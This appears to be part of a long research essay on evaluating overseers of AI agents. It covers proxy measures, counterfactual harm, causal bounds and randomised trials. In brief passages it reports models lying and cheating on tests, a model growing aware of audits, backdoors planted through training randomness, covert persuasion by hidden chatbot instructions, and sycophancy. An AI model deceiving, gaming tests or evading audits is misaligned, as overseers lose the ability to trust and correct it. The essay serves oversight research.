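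The argument applies best to failures that stay hidden until it is too late to fix them, but many failures have been found earlier. Leike recalls in *Alignment is not solved* that several models released in early 2025 lied or cheated on tests at worrying rates. Developers noticed, changed the training, and had much better-behaved models by the end of the year, so repeated trials did correct these errors. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode" because people could still read and understand what the models produced.

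### How a proxy outcome failed in medicine

When evaluators cannot measure the real outcome, they often measure a proxy for it. Doctors did this when they judged drugs for heart attack patients by whether the drugs suppressed extra, irregular heartbeats. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that such heartbeats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them effectively, and the FDA approved the drugs for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had yet tested whether they reduced deaths.

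The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Its investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and found one that suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75%. They then randomly assigned these 1,727 patients to receive either the active drug or a placebo. Every patient in the comparison was therefore someone for whom a drug had already succeeded by the proxy. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

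| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The two groups did not differ in fainting, heart failure or repeat heart attacks, so tracking these milder problems would not have revealed the danger.

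Fleming and DeMets sum up the mistake as "A correlate does not a surrogate make." The extra beats did predict death, but that isn't enough to make them a good proxy. A treatment's effect on the proxy must also predict its effect on the outcome. The beats might be a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, in which case a drug could suppress them without repairing the damage. A drug can also do harm through a mechanism unrelated to the proxy. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* mentions one possible explanation for the deaths, which is that the drugs slowed electrical signals in the heart and so made it easier for the signals to circulate and trigger new arrhythmias.

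A proxy that works for one treatment may not work for others. In a Scandinavian trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and deaths by 30%. But across 50 earlier trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol, overall deaths rose by 1%, because an increase in deaths from other causes outweighed the drop in deaths from heart disease. Researchers had to count deaths to find out whether lowering cholesterol had reduced them.

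A proxy for an AI system's alignment could fail in the same way. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic's best overall measure in January 2026 was an automated audit, in which one AI system tries to get a model to misbehave and another judges the transcript. Training can improve the score by making the model behave better or by making it better at recognising audits. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. The final model was less aware and less misaligned, and Leike's best guess is that awareness explains little of the recent progress. This is reassuring about one way the proxy could fail, but Anthropic already knew to look for it. The heart trial's investigators could detect harm without knowing how the drugs might cause it, because they could count deaths.

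### Leike's argument that evaluation is easier

Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that people can get useful alignment research out of AI systems because evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. People can tell which team is winning a football game without being able to play, and can compare phones without being able to build one. Leike thinks this also holds for research. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else.

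The agreement figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether experts could judge research ideas without seeing the results. They took 45 pairs of ideas on language models from published papers and asked five experts per pair which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance, though with only 45 pairs the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Random guessing would produce 69% agreement, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority.

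The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and they judged descriptions of ideas rather than finished research. Reviewers of a finished paper can see the results, so Leike's claim could still be true of most research. The claim is less convincing when nobody can run the decisive experiment, because reviewers then have to predict its outcome.

Leike also warned in 2022 that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For example, someone can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this would miss it. A commenter in the forum discussion *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that the problem arises even when nobody intends to deceive, because selecting research that looks promising to reviewers also selects research that fools them. Leike accepts that developers can optimize too hard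 for any such measure, but expects some measures to be useful for a while.

By January 2026, Leike was making a more modest version of the argument, that developers only need an AI system as good at alignment research as people are. People can understand its work because the work is in their own field. Developers could also ask models to replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication would expose results that were due to chance but would repeat any mistake in the method.

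### Waiting for fuzzy work to produce measurable results

Another reply is that nobody needs to judge fuzzy work directly if it eventually affects something measurable. Griffin accepts this argument for capabilities research. It is hard to judge a document on company culture, but a company can see the document's effect on profit. Similarly, a good idea for improving a model eventually raises the model's benchmark scores.

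Some alignment research works this way too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each failure, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues then tested whether the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen, to simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements mostly carried over, but not when the agents had optimised for just one benchmark.

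The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' method was the best of roughly 150.

These tests resemble the lower steps of Griffin's ladder. A method that still works on unfamiliar tests and a larger model is less likely to have only exploited a benchmark. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks, and they distinguish this work from hard-to-supervise problems such as scalable oversight. Their results show that agents can make progress once people have found a good measure. Bowkis and colleagues worry about whether people can tell that a measure is good, and what will happen when agents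 start to design measures themselves.

### Hubinger's suggestion: markets and forecasts

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, looks for lessons in how societies discover new things. People run experiments and review each other's work, but Hubinger considers markets perhaps the most successful method. An inventor who convinces investors that an idea will work gets money for it long before the product succeeds or fails. The AI equivalent would be to train models to make accurate forecasts, and then reward other models for ideas that change those forecasts. Hubinger thinks this approach is still very underexplored.

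This approach depends on good forecasters, and AI systems are getting better at forecasting. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and let it search older papers. It picked the better idea in 64.4% of the set of pairs on which the experts had done poorly, and in 77% of a larger test set. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models to predict how much each of 269 proposed changes would raise or lower a machine-learning system's score, then compared the predictions with the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, but its predictions explained only about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated large effects. Bansal and colleagues conclude that forecasts can help researchers choose which experiments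 to run, but cannot replace the experiments.

Forecasters also learn from results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that giving models records of past experiments made them considerably better at ranking new ones in the same setting. Developers can therefore use a steady supply of outcomes to train forecasters and find out which ones to trust, even if those outcomes do not cover the question at hand.

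This makes forecasts most promising for results that arrive slowly. A developer could score forecasters on thousands of completed drug trials or expired insurance policies, then use the best forecasters for cases still in progress. With a one-off event, the developer has to assume that forecasters who do well on other questions will also do well on this one. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about training a model to predict the results of honesty tests. Even if the model learns to predict the results well, its forecasts will be an unreliable measure of honesty if the tests are.

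Market prices would probably also understate the risk that an AI system will cause a global disaster. Traders who correctly bet on the disaster may have nobody left to pay them, while those who bet that the system is safe can collect if they are right.

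## Why outcomes do not show whether an agent harmed a person

The finance agent's client was £400 poorer after the three months, but the bank's records do not show how much money the client would have had without the agent. The definition of harm partly determines what an evaluator can still learn about it from outcomes.

### What counts as harm

On the most widely accepted definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off overall without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They compare the action with a default action, which for the finance agent might be leaving the client's money where it was. Let y be the actual outcome, y* an outcome that the default action might have led to, and U a measure of how well off the client is. Then

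harm = Σ P(y* | what happened) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible values of y*. The formula for benefit is the same with the two values of U swapped.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the client who lost £400 would have lost £900 without the agent, and a 30% chance that the client would have gained £50. The expected harm is 0.3 × £450 = £135, and the expected benefit is 0.7 × £500 = £350. In fact, the agent either harmed the client by £450 or did no harm, and the evaluator does not know which. The evaluator also has to get the 70% from a source other than the bank's records.

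Subtracting the harm from the benefit gives £215, the average difference the agent made. The same average difference can come with very different amounts of harm. Richens and colleagues imagine two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Out of 100 patients, the first treatment cures 60 and does nothing for the other 40, of whom 20 recover anyway. The second cures 80 and kills 20, of whom 10 would have survived untreated. Both treatments leave 80 patients alive and 20 dead, so a hospital that recorded only who lived and who died could not tell them apart, even though the first harms nobody and the second harms 10.

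In an example from the same paper, an AI assistant manages an investment for a woman called Alice. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. A risk-averse assistant never makes the trade, and may cancel the investment instead, because its objective penalizes ordinary market swings. An assistant penalized only for losses relative to leaving the investment alone never lowers Alice's expected return. To build the second assistant, a developer needs to know which losses would have happened anyway.

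### Two hard cases for the definition

The counterfactual account seems to give the wrong answer when something else would have caused the same harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case by the philosopher Ben Bradley in which Batman dies of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off, and the account implies that it did not harm him. If the finance agent pays £400 to a fraudster whom the client would have paid the next day, the account likewise implies that the payment did not harm the client, but most people would say that it did.

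Another problem with the account is that it counts failures to help as harm. In another example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. By the same reasoning, an agent that only has permission to pay bills would harm its client by not finding a better savings account.

Beckers and colleagues repair the definition in two ways. First, they replace the simple comparison with a test of causation that can hold some facts fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Second, they add a default level of well-being and count an outcome as harm only if it falls below that level. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so going without them does not harm him. If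 he had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and going without them would have harmed him.

Richens and colleagues handle these cases by choosing a default action and which causal paths to count. In their version of the first case, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. They ignore the path by which Alice's robbery stopped Eve's, and find that Alice harmed Bob. When Alice declines to give Bob clubs, they treat not giving them as the default action, so she does no harm. If Bob had already paid for the clubs in a shop where Alice worked, the default would be to hand them over.

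Each proposal has awkward cases of its own. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that someone who asks whether the drug was harmful should use no treatment as the default.

In a counterexample to the careful test of causation, a soldier is drowning and an officer decides not to attempt a rescue. A sharpshooter kills the soldier, but a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier if the officer had attempted the rescue. The test allows us to hold fixed that the second sharpshooter never fired, so it implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way.

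These disputes affect which comparison an evaluator should make, but both proposals require a claim about what would have happened under other conditions. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) prefer to avoid such claims about individuals and to call a treatment harmful if it makes people worse off on average than the existing treatment does, which a trial can measure.

Their objection to the counterfactual definition is that it can rank treatments in a circle. They imagine three options for tuberculosis patients, with six possible outcomes scored from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

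| Option | Outcomes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 score 1, 5/6 score 4 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 score 2, 1/2 score 5 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 score 3, 1/6 score 6 | 3.5 |

At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds would do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A doctor who switched treatments whenever the switch helped at least as many patients as it harmed could end up choosing the treatment that harms the most patients compared with no treatment.

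This is a good reason not to choose treatments by counting the people harmed. It is less of a problem for an overseer who has to say whether one client was harmed, because that requires only one comparison. The average definition doesn't answer that question. An agent that leaves most clients richer and ruins a few can be harmless on average, but the ruined clients would still want to know whether the agent was to blame.

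### The argument step by step

The case against using outcomes as harm labels rests on three premises:

1. To score an overseer's verdicts case by case, an evaluator needs a label for each trajectory.
2. Whether the agent harmed a client depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to that client otherwise.
3. No client can live through the same three months both with the agent and without it.
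4. Therefore, the outcomes alone do not supply the labels.

An evaluator cannot avoid the first premise by checking only totals, because the totals can match even when the overseer has flagged the wrong people. For example, an agent might harm 5% of clients and the overseer might flag a different 5%. Neither the harmed clients nor the developer could then rely on the overseer's verdicts.

The second premise depends on the definition of harm. Some philosophers define harm as causing a bad state such as pain, disease or death, which may be visible without comparing it to what would have happened otherwise. But showing that the agent caused the bad state usually requires that comparison. The definition also leaves out some clear harms. Richens and colleagues point out that a thief who takes half of a lottery winner's money harms the winner, although having half a jackpot is not a bad state.

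Statisticians call the third premise the fundamental problem of causal inference. An evaluator can rerun an AI model on the same task, but a client who later spends three months without the agent will be older, have different savings and face a different market.

This conclusion applies only to outcomes by themselves. Sometimes an evaluator knows enough about the world to work out what would have happened otherwise. They can then combine that knowledge with the outcome to produce a label, which is only as reliable as the knowledge.

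### What a randomised trial leaves open

A randomised trial can show what would have happened, on average, without the agent. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns people to manage their finances with or without the agent. After three months, 70% of those with the agent can pay their debts, compared with 60% of those without it. Assume the trial is large enough to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Because the groups were alike at the start, the evaluator can infer that 60% of the people with the agent would have been able to pay their debts without it, but cannot identify which people those are.

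Count a person as harmed if they would have been solvent without the agent and are insolvent with it. Write *h* for the share of people harmed. The trial fixes the totals in the following table, and the other entries follow from *h*:

| | Solvent with the agent | Insolvent with the agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent without it | 0.6 − h | h | 0.6 |
| Insolvent without it | 0.1 + h | 0.3 − h | 0.4 |
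| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

No entry can be negative, so *h* must be at least 0 and at most 0.3. More generally, if a share p₀ of people do well without the agent and a share p₁ do well with it, then

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) gives an equivalent formula. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the bounds for the share of people a change harms, and proves that no tighter bounds are possible without further information. Enrolling more people would make the 60% and 70% figures more precise but would not narrow the range between the bounds.

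At one end of the range, the agent rescues 100 out of 1,000 people from insolvency and harms nobody. At the other end, it rescues 400 but makes 300 people insolvent who would otherwise have stayed solvent. Either way, 700 people end up solvent, so the trial's results cannot show which of these happened.

Suppose an overseer reads the 1,000 trajectories and flags 150 of them as harmful, and all 150 of these clients are insolvent. If the agent harmed exactly these 150, and the other 150 insolvent clients would have become insolvent without it, the overseer has a sensitivity and specificity of 100%. If the agent instead harmed only the other 150, every flag is wrong and the overseer has missed every harmed client. Even an evaluator who knew that the agent had harmed 150 people could not tell from the trial which of these had happened.

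Outcomes show whether some of the verdicts are correct. If solvency is all that matters, a client who stayed solvent was not harmed, so any flag on that client is wrong. Outcomes don't show whether the agent harmed the 300 insolvent clients, and those are the verdicts an overseer most needs to get right. Tian and Pearl also give bounds on the share of bad outcomes that an exposure caused, and for these 300 insolvencies the bounds run from 0 to 100%.

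Trials can show more when an agent does a lot of damage. Suppose 10% of people became insolvent without the agent and 30% with it. Then at least two-thirds of the insolvencies among its users would not have happened without it. Courts have often held a defendant responsible when an exposure more than doubled a risk. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious, because the exposure then caused more than half of the cases among the people exposed, provided they were otherwise like those who were not. The rule does not help with an agent that lowers the overall risk of insolvency but ruins some of its clients.

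An evaluator could get an exact answer by assuming that the agent affects everybody in the same direction. In the original trial the agent reduced insolvency, so this would mean assuming that it never made a solvent person insolvent. The share harmed would then be zero by assumption.

Better statistics will not remove the gap either. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves the tightest bounds the data allow for cases with any number of treatments and outcomes, such as several agents and several levels of debt. Even these bounds usually leave a range rather than a single value.

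The problem affects training as well as evaluation. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for every score calculated from an AI system's actions and the outcomes, there is some environment in which a system that maximises the score will do needless harm, even if the developer retrains it there. Their proof constructs environments with identical outcome statistics but different amounts of harm, so no score based on those statistics can distinguish them.

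### How long trajectories make the problem worse

The difficulties described so far would also apply to a single pill or a single trade, but a trajectory of 2,000 actions over three months adds more.

Harm can build up through steps that each look harmless. If the agent makes 200 trades that each cost £2 in fees, an overseer who reviews them one at a time could reasonably pass them all, even though together they account for the whole £400 loss. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, but over many sessions the replies may make it harder for the user to consider other explanations. This is an illustration rather than a finding, and Li and colleagues stress that repetition can also help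 people, such as by supporting learning.

Reading the whole trajectory reveals the pattern but does not show what would have happened without it. The actions also depend on each other. If the agent had not moved the client's savings in the second week, it might have bought a different fund in the fifth. To identify which actions caused the harm, an evaluator would need a counterfactual for each action and for combinations of them.

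Harms and benefits from different parts of a trajectory can also cancel out. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) separates the direct effects of a treatment from those that work through an intermediate step. A version of its example for the finance agent might have two equally large groups of clients. In one group, the agent's trades lose money, but its reminders to spend less make up for the losses. In the other, the trades make money, but the reminders backfire. Nobody is worse off overall, yet each part of the agent's work harms half of its clients. A developer would want to know this before changing either part, but even a randomised trial can only put bounds on the share of clients that each part harms.

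Some effects take longer to appear than a study lasts. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note that controlled studies of chatbot users typically run for weeks. Participants drop out, and those who remain may behave differently because they know researchers are reading their conversations.

Waiting longer gives other causes more time to act. During three months with the agent, the client may lose a job or get divorced. Li and colleagues point out that if a user becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed to the isolation, the user may have turned to the chatbot because of it, or both. They cite a four-week experiment in which people who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so the experiment does not show that more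 use caused the worse outcomes.

The same uncertainty applies to the most serious cases. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) mentions two people who reportedly died by suicide after using companion chatbots intensively for weeks or months, and notes that the accounts do not establish causation. The conversations cannot show whether the person would otherwise have lived, but they may show that a chatbot responded terribly, which is reason enough to change it.

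The evaluator also has to choose what to compare the agent with, such as the client acting alone, a savings account, a human adviser or a rival agent. The obvious alternative to a single payment is not paying, but there are many alternatives to three months of financial management, and they differ more as time passes.

Beckers and colleagues describe how the choice of comparison could become a legal dispute. A hospital uses an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors, but the system misses one patient's operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the system's reading with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy, and that the fair comparison is with other outcomes the policy could have produced. More data about the scan would not settle which comparison is right.

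Finally, the agent may change what the client wants. Suppose a cautious client reads the agent's cheerful messages about the stock market for three months and starts to enjoy taking risks. The client now likes having a riskier portfolio, but would have been horrified by it when signing up. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) asks which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve, and argues that common training methods may reward systems for influencing those preferences. If an evaluator uses only the later preferences, an agent can improve its record by persuading clients to like what it does. But an evaluator who uses only the earlier ones would count every change of mind as a loss, even when it followed from good advice.

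Users' ratings are poor labels for harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which a chatbot might have disempowered its user. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up at a higher rate than conversations in general. The ratings reflect what people thought at the time and may not predict what they would think later. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) adds that long-term use could shift people's views and expectations without their noticing, in which case asking them later may not reveal the harm either.

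### Harm that is visible in the record

Judging whether an agent harmed someone still requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but for some harms ordinary knowledge is enough to make it. If the agent sends £400 of the client's savings to a stranger, anybody can see that the money would otherwise have stayed in the account.

Evaluators can test whether an overseer notices unauthorised transfers, forged instructions or missed payments, because the trajectory shows whether these happened. But an overseer who catches every theft may still miss 200 unnecessary trades. Finding a theft also doesn't show whether the client ended up worse off overall, since an agent that stole £400 may have saved the same client £5,000 on a mortgage. Most people would still call the theft harmful and want to stop the agent.

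An evaluator can also use share prices to calculate what the client's old portfolio would have been worth if nobody had touched it, because a small investor's trades barely affect the market. But the evaluator cannot tell from this whether the client would have panicked and sold everything in the second month.

### Replaying the same client in a simulation

An evaluator could replace real clients with simulated ones. Richens and colleagues note that simulations are an exception to the usual problem, because the experimenter knows and controls all the randomness. A program can run a simulated client through three months with the agent, then restart with the same income, bills and market shocks but without the agent. The difference between the two runs is the agent's effect on that client. This gives the evaluator a harm label for every trajectory without risking real clients' money.

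But the labels are correct only for the simulated clients. Mitchell and colleagues report that most user simulators cover only a few sessions and become less realistic over longer periods. They also have trouble keeping a character consistent as its circumstances change, and may fall back on stereotypes about the kind of person they imitate. A simulator is unlikely to reveal a harm that was absent from its training data. Li and colleagues accept using simulated users to explore how a chatbot behaves, but insist that claims about its effects on people need evidence from real people.

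Simulations therefore suit some parts of the finance agent's work better than others. A program can reproduce fees, interest and overdraft charges because they follow written rules, but no such rules determine how a client reacts to losing a third of their savings. An overseer who does badly on simulated fees probably shouldn't review real ones, but doing well with simulated clients is weaker evidence that an overseer will do well with real people, who change their minds and behaviour.

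### Narrowing the range with background data

The range from 0 to 30% assumed that the evaluator knew nothing about the clients. Kallus shows that information about them can narrow it, because the evaluator can calculate the bounds for each type of client and then take the average. Suppose half of the people in the trial have a steady income and half have an irregular one:

| Income | Solvent without the agent | Solvent with the agent | Possible share harmed |
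|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 90% | 80% | 10% to 20% |
| Irregular | 30% | 60% | 0% to 30% |
| Everyone | 60% | 70% | 5% to 25% |

The agent helps people with irregular incomes and makes things worse on average for people with steady incomes, so the evaluator now knows that it harmed at least 5% of people overall. Out of 1,000 clients, 100 have a steady income and became insolvent with the agent. The agent harmed at least 50 of them, so an overseer who flagged all 100 would be right at least half the time.

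Records of what people choose for themselves can help too. Suppose that, outside the trial, 500 of 1,000 similar people choose the agent, and 250 of them become insolvent. Of the 500 who don't use it, 200 become insolvent, for a total of 450. The trial showed that only 400 in 1,000 would become insolvent if nobody had the agent. The agent must therefore have caused at least 50 of the 250 insolvencies among its users, or 20%. This follows from Tian and Pearl's bounds for combined data and assumes that the people in the trial are like those outside it.

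*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) tightens the bounds further by using additional measurements of the people in a study, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so by using incomplete knowledge of which factors affect which. But Kallus proves that the range shrinks to a single number only if, for every type of client the agent might affect, the data predict with certainty either whether the client stays solvent with the agent or whether the client stays solvent without it. Bank records don't predict people's finances that well, so the bounds apply to groups and rarely show whether the agent harmed an individual client.

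### Asking a panel of experts

An evaluator could also ask a panel of accountants and lawyers to read each trajectory and decide whether the agent harmed the client. Courts make similar decisions when they award damages. Panels are most convincing when the chain of events is short and well understood. If an insurer rejected a claim because the agent had failed to pay the premium and the policy had lapsed, experts can say with some confidence what would have happened if the agent had paid.

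A panel judging three months of trading and budgeting has less evidence to use. It has to estimate what the client would have done alone, and nobody can check that estimate, so the panel is another overseer with unknown error rates.

The bounds can expose some bad panels. In the trial with income data, a panel must be wrong if it blamed the agent for fewer than 50 or more than 250 insolvencies per 1,000 clients, or for none of the insolvencies among clients with steady incomes. A panel that blamed the agent for 75 insolvencies in each income group would pass both checks, but many of those could still be the wrong clients' insolvencies.

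## Evidence from trials and records of real use

An evaluator who cannot tell whether an agent harmed a particular client can still find out how a group of clients fared. Randomised trials can show whether the clients did better because an overseer stepped in. Records of real use cover far more people than a trial can, and they show how common a problem is if someone can recognise it in the records.

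### An eight-week trial of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a company could shift its users' opinions by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions. They built a chatbot service resembling ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks:

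- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone). It was to do so in a sentence or two, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

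The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 percentage point for the covert arguments and 21 for the conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the covert arguments' effect on that question runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero.

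Velez and colleagues could attribute the difference in average opinion to the instructions because random assignment had made the groups alike at the start and about 81% of each group answered the final survey. They didn't have to read the covert group's 92,308 chat sessions or work out why anyone had changed their mind.

One reason for the small effect is that 40% of the covert group never encountered the topic. The instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the average effect on them was 0.034/0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

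The small effect is unlikely to be due to an insensitive survey, because an earlier test did detect persuasion. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or was balanced. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

The comparison between 1 point and 21 is uneven because participants gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation, whereas the covert arguments might have come weeks earlier. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it, so it is unclear how much of the 21 points would have lasted.

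The trial does not show whose opinions changed. A net shift of 1 in 100 could mean that the chatbot persuaded one person in 100 and affected nobody else, or that it persuaded 11 and pushed 10 the other way. An overseer could not tell which from the transcripts, which would show who had encountered the arguments, because exposure was a poor guide to the effect. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, yet the instructions did not shift their opinions any more.

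Other trials have tested for effects closer to harm. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Its title states the main finding. Comparing the flattering and neutral chatbots isolates the effect of flattery. The group without a chatbot is a weaker comparison because its members had nothing to do between the first and last surveys.

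In a four-week experiment, heavier chatbot users had worse outcomes, but Li and colleagues report that the experiment found no significant effect of the randomly assigned conditions. An evaluator who had only the usage records might have blamed the chatbot for the worse outcomes.

### Randomising the response to a flag

A trial can also test an overseer. Suppose a bank's overseer reviews the finance agents' trajectories as they run and flags 200 of them, each for a different client. The bank stops the agent for 100 of these clients, chosen at random, and lets it continue for the other 100. Three months later, 20 of the first group and 35 of the second are insolvent. Stopping the agent after a flag therefore prevented an estimated 15 insolvencies per 100 clients. Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3 to 27.

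This result does not yet show that the overseer chose the right clients, because stopping the agent might have helped any 200 people. To find out, the bank would also have to stop the agent at random for some of the clients whom the overseer passed. Suppose it does this with another 200:

| | Insolvent if stopped | Insolvent if continued | Insolvencies averted by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged clients | 20 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 15 per 100 |
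| Passed clients | 12 of 100 | 10 of 100 | −2 per 100 |

Stopping the agent helped the flagged clients and, if anything, hurt the others. The difference of 17 per 100 (95% confidence interval about 2 to 32) is evidence that the overseer can pick out clients who are better off without the agent. If stopping had averted 15 insolvencies in both rows, flagging clients at random would have worked just as well.

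The same method can compare two overseers. If both flag a trajectory or both pass it, the bank would treat the client the same way under either overseer, so it only needs to randomise cases where they disagree. If stopping the agent helps the clients whom only the first overseer flags but has no effect on those whom only the second flags, the first is the better choice.

The bank still would not know which clients it had saved. Under the bounds on individual harm, letting the agent continue harmed at least 15 of the 100 flagged clients and possibly all 35 who became insolvent. If the bank randomises only flagged cases, it learns nothing about the harm the overseer missed, so it cannot calculate the overseer's sensitivity.

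A correct flag can also come too late to prevent harm, for example after the agent has sent a client's savings to a fraudster. That flag would look useless in the trial, which measures whether acting on flags prevents later harm. Preventing later harm is most of what a bank wants from an overseer watching live accounts, but an overseer who reviews finished trajectories needs a different test.

Letting an agent continue after a flag is sometimes unethical. A bank should not allow a theft to proceed for the sake of a control group, and a chatbot company should act when an overseer believes a user is suicidal. Randomising is easier to defend when nobody knows whether stopping helps, the possible losses are small or refundable, and clients have agreed to take part. Somebody should watch the results and be able to end the trial early, as the heart trial's investigators did. Velez and colleagues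 told participants beforehand that they might encounter persuasive material, and had software alert them immediately to unsafe conversations.

The bank could limit the trial to borderline flags, or compare stopping the agent with another safeguard, such as phoning the client before each large payment. If it cannot randomise, it can compare clients on either side of its own cut-off. Suppose the overseer scores each trajectory from 0 to 100 and the bank stops every agent whose trajectory scores 50 or more. Clients whose agents score 49 and 51 are probably much alike, but only those with a 51 lose the agent. A sudden drop in insolvencies at the cut-off would suggest that stopping the agent helps, though only in cases near the cut-off.

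### Looking for harm in real conversations

Trials of a few thousand people will miss harms that affect one user in 10,000. Invented test scenarios can provoke rare failures, but they do not show how likely such situations are in real use (Schwettmann 2025, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*). Schwettmann, who works at Transluce, suggests measuring behaviour directly in users' data where a developer has access to it. This requires a definition of the behaviour, and people struggle to agree on what counts as sycophancy, for example. Transluce's tool Docent turns an intuitive description into detailed criteria, which experts can criticise.

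Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* applied this approach to 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. The researchers could rarely tell a user's true values from a conversation, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot that confirms a user's delusion creates severe potential for "reality distortion", whether or not the user believes the chatbot.

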